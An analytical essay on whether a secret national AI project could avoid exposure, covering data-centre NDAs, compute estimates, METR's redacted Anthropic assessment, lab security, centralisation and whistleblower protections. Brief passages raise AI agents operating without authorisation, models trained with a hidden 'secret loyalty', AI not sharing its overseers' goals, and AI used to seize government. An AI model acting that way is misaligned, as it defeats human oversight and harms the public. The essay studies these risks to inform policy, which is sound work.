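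In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a national AI project could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, using 7.4 gigawatts of power. The whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI projected how much Nvidia hardware American companies would buy and assumed that one project would receive most of it. On those projections, a project that large would have needed nearly all of the country's new capacity.

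The boom has since made such a project smaller relative to the industry's spending. Epoch AI compared it to the Apollo program at its peak, which would now cost about $244 billion a year, or about 36% of the $670 billion the largest companies are spending in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the $670 billion pays for buildings as well as chips and some of the clusters are abroad. But a project with a 36% share could leave out some of the five main owners, and being able to choose helped the government a lot in the glassmaker example.

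The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. It assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and that the project uses 40% of their capacity. OpenAI reported having 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million of them would need about 29 gigawatts. Even if newer chips needed half as much power, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, twice the original estimate.

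A project's power requirement affects how many sites it needs, and each new site involves another set of local institutions. One data centre proposed for Mason County, Kentucky, would draw 2.2 gigawatts by 2031. A project of 7.4 gigawatts would need four sites of that size, and one of 15 gigawatts would need seven. If each site involves a utility, a main builder, a county and a state development office, the smaller project would involve sixteen local institutions and the larger twenty-eight. Epoch AI thinks the power for a 7.4-gigawatt project could be concentrated in one place, which would reduce the sixteen to four.

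### What data-centre agreements hide

Developers already ask many of these local institutions to keep quiet. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports an NBC News review of more than thirty proposed data centres in fourteen states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres, and he thinks the true number is probably higher. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes agreements that covered a company's negotiations with local and state officials in Louisiana and took residents by surprise.

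The agreements usually hide which company is behind a project, and sometimes what it plans to build. In Mason County a man who would not give his own name offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for his farm. The man said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not identify it or say what it wanted to build. If Grosser signed an NDA, he would learn a little about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but still not the company's name.

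Grosser refused, and later told the story to reporters. The company had asked for his signature before explaining its plans, so he could reveal little more than that somebody wanted his land. Eighteen of the twenty residents who received offers agreed to sell.

Companies say they want to keep their plans from competitors until they announce them. Developers also argue that NDAs help them comply with insider trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. The concern is reasonable, given how much suspicious trading there was before buyouts.

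The projects in Kainz's report came to light in several ways:

- In Mason County, officials told a public meeting about the data centre five months after Grosser turned down the offer. The regional power cooperative's records from July 2025 also mentioned a new customer that wanted 2.2 gigawatts.
- In Pima County, Arizona, somebody leaked a $3.6 billion proposal called Project Blue to a local news outlet. A county memo, which NBC News obtained with a public records request, named Amazon Web Services.
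- In Farmington, Minnesota, residents were six months into the planning process before they learned that the project was a data centre, according to an environmental group.

So the agreements seem to have delayed discovery of these projects by months. But reporters could only review proposals they had heard of, a problem that also affects Grimes's data and the cartels. The developers also expected to announce their projects eventually, so they may not have tried hard to keep them hidden longer.

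Unlike most institutions trusted with a secret, local governments may be legally required to disclose what they know. They hold public meetings, answer records requests and have elected members who may think silence betrays their voters. Matt Heinz, a Pima County supervisor, said he didn't know the agreement covered him until a developer's spokesperson accused him of violating it. The law can also allow secrecy. Kentucky exempts records about a business's possible location from disclosure if its interest is not yet public, and officials used the exemption to reject requests about Mason County from a resident and from NBC News.

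A company's name can remain secret even after its project becomes notorious. In Saint Charles, Missouri, thousands of residents campaigned against a 440-acre data centre called Project Cumulus. The mayor, who had signed an NDA, spent months asking the developers to let him share details, but they refused. The developers eventually withdrew the proposal, and the company behind it had still not identified itself. Residents can therefore stop a project without knowing whose it is, so hiding only the customer would not protect a national project from local opposition.

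The most useful feature of these agreements for a secret AI project may be how common they are. Anonymous data centres are normal, so a county official who signs an agreement for an unnamed company has no particular reason to suspect a government project. The project could then keep its buildings in plain view, like the Glomar Explorer, while hiding its purpose from almost everyone in the bottom three layers of the table.

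### Hiding progress inside a public company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google openly develop advanced AI, but they can hide an unreleased system or evidence that research has sped up. Doing so requires no new building and gives the power company no new customer. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for research and development and the other half to serve users. If the same split applied at the end of the year, research and development had almost 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says a million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. A company could therefore do a great deal of secret research on chips it is already known to have, and satellite images and power data would not distinguish that research from the rest of its work.

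The best-documented case of hidden progress is from Anthropic. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

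Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

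In Pozen's terms, the assessment made a deep secret shallower. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it, so the public knows that more evidence exists and roughly what it is about. Seeing that evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine them.

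Anthropic's internal results contained the clearest sign that research was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the company's released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

Outsiders also learned some of this late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but it was published in November, almost four months later. That is a long delay if research is moving at twice its former speed. METR, which had seen a private version of the company's August report, agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early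 warning threshold.

Anthropic has since withheld the redacted evidence from a legislature too. A British House of Commons committee asked the company about the redactions in November. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to provide the unredacted report, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

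A secret frontier AI project needs to trust very few institutions. If one developer hides its progress, its cloud providers can supply it without being told, so it has to trust only itself and any evaluator it lets in. A national project that hid its purpose would need to trust more. Suppose one government agency ran it with two developers and five chip owners, all of whom would probably demand an explanation for such large orders. That makes eight trusted institutions. With an h of 2% a year, and leaving aside people and traces, a single developer would have a 90% chance of keeping its secret for five years, and the eight institutions would have a 45% chance. With an h of 0.1%, both chances would be above 95%.

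The number of institutions that must stay silent could rise if developers accept more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Each organisation would become a trusted institution, with its own staff and computers and its own views on what the public should know.

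### How well AI companies keep secrets

Some of AI companies' secrets leak easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares research methods with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a method may exist in code, documents, messages and many people's memories, and an employee can give it away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Experts consulted for the paper rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

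They treat compartmentalisation as the main defence and define five levels of protection. Most leading developers might already take many of the measures in the lower levels. The top two would change how a company works by requiring government-standard vetting and restricting researchers' travel and communication, and some measures might be impossible without the government's help. This would be a much bigger change for AI companies that grew out of an open research culture than for an established defence contractor.

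The companies' records differ but don't give a clear ranking. Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them online, in breach of the terms of access. In the same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, which the public learned from The New York Times in 2024. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure while he worked there. These incidents differ in kind, and larger companies have more to steal and more reporters watching them, so a count of known incidents would be a poor measure of h.

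A company can be open about one thing and secretive about another. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, yet OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of power. Meta has released the weights of several Llama models for anyone to download. Google DeepMind used to publish much of its research, but by 2025 it had begun to delay some papers for competitive reasons, according to the Financial Times.

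Companies may also guard their progress more closely than they guard evidence about safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate without authorisation. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The contrast with the November assessment suggests this difference, though METR's access differed between the two.

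Agreements with employees can protect a company from exposure, but they can also cause it, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

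If a government needed the most capable AI system, it might have to use whichever company had built it. The government could not then choose the most discreet developer, just as Groves could not easily replace Oppenheimer.

### If AI systems do the research

AI could also reduce the number of witting people. If AI systems can do most of the work of AI researchers, a small group of people could direct thousands of these systems, and a project that once needed 2,000 witting people might need only 100. AI systems also lack some of the motives people have for leaking, such as wanting to confide in a friend or advance a career.

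The earlier formula gives 2,000 people a 99% chance of keeping a secret for a year at Grimes's rate, so cutting their number would make little difference. At the rate from the FBI case, the chance would be 61% for 2,000 people and 98% for 100. AI labour would therefore matter most if people are much more likely to talk than Grimes assumed, as they might be if they thought their employer was building something dangerous.

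Keeping the team small would do less to reduce the other risks of exposure. Somebody could still break into the company's computers. Each member of a small team that directed everything would know more than a member of a large one, so a single spy or whistleblower could reveal more. The AI systems might also expose the project, by mistake or because an outsider had tampered with them.

One practical objection is that AI researchers need chips to run on, so replacing people with AI makes secrecy depend more on hiding computing power, which is harder to hide. The company could partly get around this because most of the data centres would already exist, and those that serve customers look much like those that run AI researchers. It could keep the same buildings and change what the chips were doing, although its users might notice if their service got worse.

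Money is another obstacle. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Investors provide money on this scale partly because they can see users and revenue growing. A company that stopped releasing its best systems would have to explain its prospects in some other way, and any investor it told about the project would also have to keep the secret. It could instead keep selling weaker systems to the public while using better ones internally. A government could also pay for the project, but then officials and perhaps legislators would know about it.

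The staff objection seems the strongest for now. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Until that changes, a secret project will need many skilled people who understand what they are building. Even afterwards, the researchers AI replaced would remember what they had worked on, and it might attract attention if many of them left or transferred at once.

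An employee who did speak out might not be believed. AI companies and their critics have made so many dramatic claims that people could dismiss a report of a breakthrough as hype unless documents or results came with it. Warnings about the NSA were similarly discounted until Snowden leaked documents. And if the decisive period lasted only a few months, a true warning might convince people too late to matter.

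## What follows for centralised development

One can use the claim about concentration to argue for building advanced AI in a single national project. Centralising development reduces the number of trusted institutions, which means fewer leaks. Fewer leaks would be good, so centralising would be good, at least in this respect.

The evidence on whether fewer trusted institutions mean fewer leaks is mixed. The evidence from buyouts supports the claim, but the evidence from cartels shows no clear effect. Even if that step is right, the other two steps need separate arguments.

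### What a merger would leave in place

If the US government merged the five leading AI developers into one project, the number of institutions trusted with the secret would fall by at most four. TSMC, the power companies and the builders would remain, but most of them would be only suppliers and would add little risk before or after the merger.

Centralising development might make exposure more likely. At an h of 2% a year, the national project in the previous section, with its eight trusted institutions, had a 45% chance of keeping its secret for five years. At the same h, five developers that each hid their own progress would have a 61% chance of all keeping their secrets for that long.

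Centralising is more likely to keep the project hidden if the government merges the five developers into one institution, with one management and one computer network, and tells none of the chip owners. The chance of staying hidden is then 90%. If the government only puts the five companies under a common board, most of the old risk will remain, as it did with the merged glassmakers.

A leak from the merged project could also reveal more, as leaks from Los Alamos did, because one engineer might know the best methods of all five developers. The managers could prevent this by keeping the teams apart, though sharing methods is one of the main reasons to merge them.

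### Whether one project is harder to rob

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most thorough comparison of the two arrangements. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Forethought gives two reasons to expect better security from a single project. First, it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer AI models to protect. Second, it could spend more on security than any one of several smaller projects, and its close ties to the government would give it access to the government's strongest protection.

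Supporters of a single project can add that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a foreign government that wants a powerful AI system may not care which company it steals it from. If the companies' defences fail independently, the projects together are even less secure than the weakest one, because thieves who fail against that company might still succeed against another.

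Suppose five developers have yearly theft rates of 2, 2, 5, 5 and 10%. These rates are invented. The table gives the chance that two years pass without a damaging theft.

| Arrangement | Yearly rate of damaging theft | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, and a theft from any of them does the damage | 24% | 62% |
| Five developers, but only a theft from the leader matters, and its rate is 2% | 2% | 96% |
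| The same, but the leader is the most careless developer | 10% | 82% |
| One project, as secure as the best developer | 2% | 96% |
| One project, equally secure, but thieves succeed five times as often because they try harder | 10% | 82% |
| Five developers that the government has brought up to the best one's standard, and a theft from any of them does the damage | 10% | 82% |

The weakest-project argument is strong if all five developers have nearly the same technology, because merging them then raises the chance from 62% to as much as 96%. It is much weaker if one developer is well ahead, because a thief who breaks into the fifth-best company gets only the fifth-best system, and a rival state may already have something as good.

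Forethought also gives reasons why one project might not be safer. A single national project would be a more attractive target, so it might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also be large enough to have more points of entry than the separate projects combined, since some points of entry depend on the number of people and buildings, not projects. The government could also provide or require strong security for several projects. Forethought thinks companies might meet even very high standards because they have so much money at stake.

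In the table, one project that suffers five times as many successful attacks is no safer than five projects that all meet the best developer's standard. Nobody knows whether five is a realistic figure. Forethought concludes that the effect of centralising on theft is unclear, and suggests that it would protect AI systems more from weaker thieves than from China. Better defences would shut out less skilled groups, while China, one of the most capable attackers, would have more reason to try.

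The US government has started to supervise several developers without merging them. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as committing the companies to internal controls, oversight teams and independent auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. These measures mostly concern how AI systems behave, and the accord is voluntary, so they are only weak evidence that the government would impose strict rules against theft.

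### How quickly ideas leak

Ord estimates that even if an AI project were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, as happened in the American and British bomb programmes.

Atomic secrets took very different lengths of time to reach the Soviets. In July 1941, the MAUD report, a secret British study, summarised what Britain knew about building a bomb. By September the Soviets had a summary of it from John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister with access to secret files. American scientists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in May 1940, but the Soviets didn't learn of it until March 1943, a delay of nearly three years, which is outside Ord's range. The faster leak came from a government office, and a national AI project would involve more government offices than a private one.

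Ord argues that researchers need to work on safety from the start. Anyone who hoped to build powerful AI first and make it safe just before it became dangerous would have rivals only just behind them, and so almost no time left for safety.

How much of the lead disappears depends on how quickly ideas leak. Suppose a country would be 18 months ahead if nothing leaked, and its rival needs three months to use a stolen idea. If ideas leak after two months, the lead shrinks to five months, but if they leak after two years, it stays at 18 months because the rival has already worked them out itself. Ord's conclusion that almost no lead would remain therefore fits fast leaks much better than slow ones.

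A rival may also need much longer than three months. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets detailed information on the implosion bomb, but they did not have a bomb until 1949 because they still had to find uranium and build the plants. Historians often estimate that spying saved them only one or two years. A shortage of chips could similarly slow a country that had stolen a method for training AI, though a country that stole a finished system could use it as soon as it had enough chips to run it.

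Ord accepts that Soviet spying succeeded partly because of unusual circumstances, such as the many communist sympathisers the Soviets could recruit in the West. He still expects spying to remain very effective, partly because a new ideology, such as a belief in open technology, could also motivate people to spy.

The Manhattan Project was a centralised programme, so his estimate of two months to two years is for how long ideas might stay secret after centralising. This is awkward for supporters of centralising, because the short end of the range leaves little to gain. A group of separate companies might keep secrets for less time, but if a centralised project kept them for only two months, the companies would have to leak very quickly for centralising to add much to a lead.

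### Whom the secrecy would keep out

Whether fewer leaks would be good depends on who would otherwise receive them. A leak to a foreign intelligence service and a leak to a congressional committee both break the project's secrecy, but the second might stop something dangerous or illegal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes for the AI Futures Project, argues that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He guesses that the public already learns of new AI capabilities three to nine months after they first exist, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to want a longer delay. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might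 leak the secret.

Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely trust AI systems that did not share its goals. If the AI instead did what the group wanted, a few people would have unprecedented power and could even use the AI to take over the government.

Kokotajlo also explains why a company's leaders would want to tell the President about the project. If they didn't, a whistleblower might persuade him to shut it down. If he already knew and supported it, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help to discredit the story. In the formula for the exposure rate, telling the White House adds a trusted institution, which raises the risk. But Kokotajlo argues that it could reduce the overall risk by making everyone else less likely to speak or to be believed.

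An obvious objection to openness is that it helps rivals. Kokotajlo used to agree, because he expected publicity to start a race that someone would win by neglecting safety. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme after Hiroshima, which suggests that an announcement can make a rival try harder even when its spies have already told it a great deal. Kokotajlo's case is weaker if China would respond to news of AGI in the same way.

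Under his proposals, companies would still keep the model weights secret from terrorists and other thieves, but they would publish their best internal results on tests of what AI can do. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the models safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public without permission. A government could adopt all of this for one project or for several.

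Forethought's concern about secrecy is specific to development by a single project. Competing developers employ people who understand the technology well enough to recognise wrongdoing at another company, and who have a reason to expose it. If one project absorbed all these developers, few independent experts would be left. Somebody might then find it easier to give the AI a "secret loyalty" by training it to serve a particular person or group without anyone else knowing.

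Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates what independent experts can contribute. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Lau and colleagues report that his resignation went viral and that Anthropic's chief executive then called for the industry to slow down. The resignation may not have caused that call, but Coxon could compare two leading developers from the inside. After a merger, nobody could make such a comparison with current knowledge, and a researcher who resigned would have no other leading American developer to join.

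Supporters of centralising can reply that the government could design the project with legislative oversight and protected ways for staff to report problems. This would reduce secrecy only slightly. If a congressional committee with an h of 2% joined the eight trusted institutions, the chance of staying hidden for five years would fall from 45% to 41%. Twenty legislators and staff would add another 0.5% a year to the risk of exposure, at the rate from the FBI case. Forethought suggests further limits, such as forbidding the project to pay for political lobbying or invest in media companies.

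Making such limits last is harder. Competitors watch each other because their survival depends on it, whereas a government can change its own policy. Forethought has not seen a plan that it considers nearly robust enough to stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become extremely powerful. The Crypto AG case supports this worry, since Swiss intelligence knew about the operation for 26 years before the country's defence ministers did. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but Forethought warns that nobody should be very confident either way.

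### What AI staff can legally report

Protected reporting would be a considerable change for AI workers in the United States, which has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is broader.

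An engineer who believes a new AI system is dangerous may not be able to point to any law it breaks. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. One of them, Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign the promise the company then asked of departing staff.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some AI employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers safety warnings only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also reduced how many people qualify.

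Members of Congress have proposed broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to people who work on AI in private companies. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill, but also covered contractors. Including contractors could matter for the outside evaluators to whom AI companies now give access. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that Grassley's original bill might not cover people under contract to test AI models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws.

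Other proposals have been less consistent about protecting whistleblowers. The draft Great American AI Act included protections, but the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July 2026, left them out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill would have let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the government, but would not have protected the job of an employee who did so. In September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) still listed whistleblower protections among the measures needing Congress's attention. In October, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill to protect whistleblowers at any company the Federal Trade Commission regulates.

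Centralising could give some AI staff more whistleblower protection under existing law. If the government took over the developers and employed their researchers directly, the researchers might come under the Whistleblower Protection Act, with its broader standard, but they would not if they stayed at private contractors. In either case, if the government classified the project, staff might have very few people to whom they could lawfully report concerns.

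Better protection for whistleblowers does not have to help spies or thieves. An employee who can safely report a danger to a regulator or a congressional committee has less reason to go to a newspaper, where a rival government would also read the story.

### What other countries could conclude from silence

Secrecy that protects a project from theft can also make an international agreement harder to reach. Suppose two countries agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Each will want to know that the other isn't building it in secret. A year without leaks is good evidence of this if a secret project would very probably leak, but much weaker evidence if a few loyal firms hold all the capacity and could keep the secret for years.

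Suppose one country thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating. If a secret project would have a 60% chance of being discovered within a year, a year without a discovery lowers that estimate to about 9%. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the estimate falls only to about 18%. A country that wants others to believe its promises therefore has a reason to make any secret project of its own easier to discover.

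*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant partly to encourage people to speak up about secret projects. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited AI training and banned research leading towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers and track job changes among people who had worked on banned topics, and some auditors would work permanently inside high-risk organisations.

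The draft also protects anyone who gives the coalition or a member country credible information about a violation in good faith:

- It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as family members and close associates who help or are at risk.
- Countries may not let anyone punish these people, whether by dismissal, prosecution, violence or restrictions on travel.
- Non-disclosure agreements that would prevent such a report have no legal force.
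- The coalition must provide secure reporting channels, with the option of anonymity.
- Member countries must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, and help them travel safely.

Including suppliers is sensible, since a chip maker or power company may notice something odd even if the organisers never told it the secret. Scher and colleagues reason that people working on a secret AI project might fear superintelligence themselves and want to report the project if doing so were safer. They also think the possibility of being reported would deter governments from cheating. They consider paying whistleblowers, but note that other countries might see this as bribing citizens to betray their own governments.

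Whistleblower protection can only work through people who know enough to report. If it raised each such person's chance of reporting to 1% a year, a secret project with 500 of them would have a 99% chance of at least one report within a year, and a project with 50 would have a 39% chance. At the rate from the FBI case, the chances would be 12% and 1%. The 1% annual rate is invented, but the comparison suggests that protection would be least effective against projects in which a small, loyal team uses AI systems to do most of the research, which are the projects other countries should worry about most.

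A whistleblower's report also has to lead to action. Under the draft treaty, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal request, but the Executive Council has to approve the request by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. If one did, the other would have to decide how far to trust the whistleblower, with only its own intelligence services to check the story.
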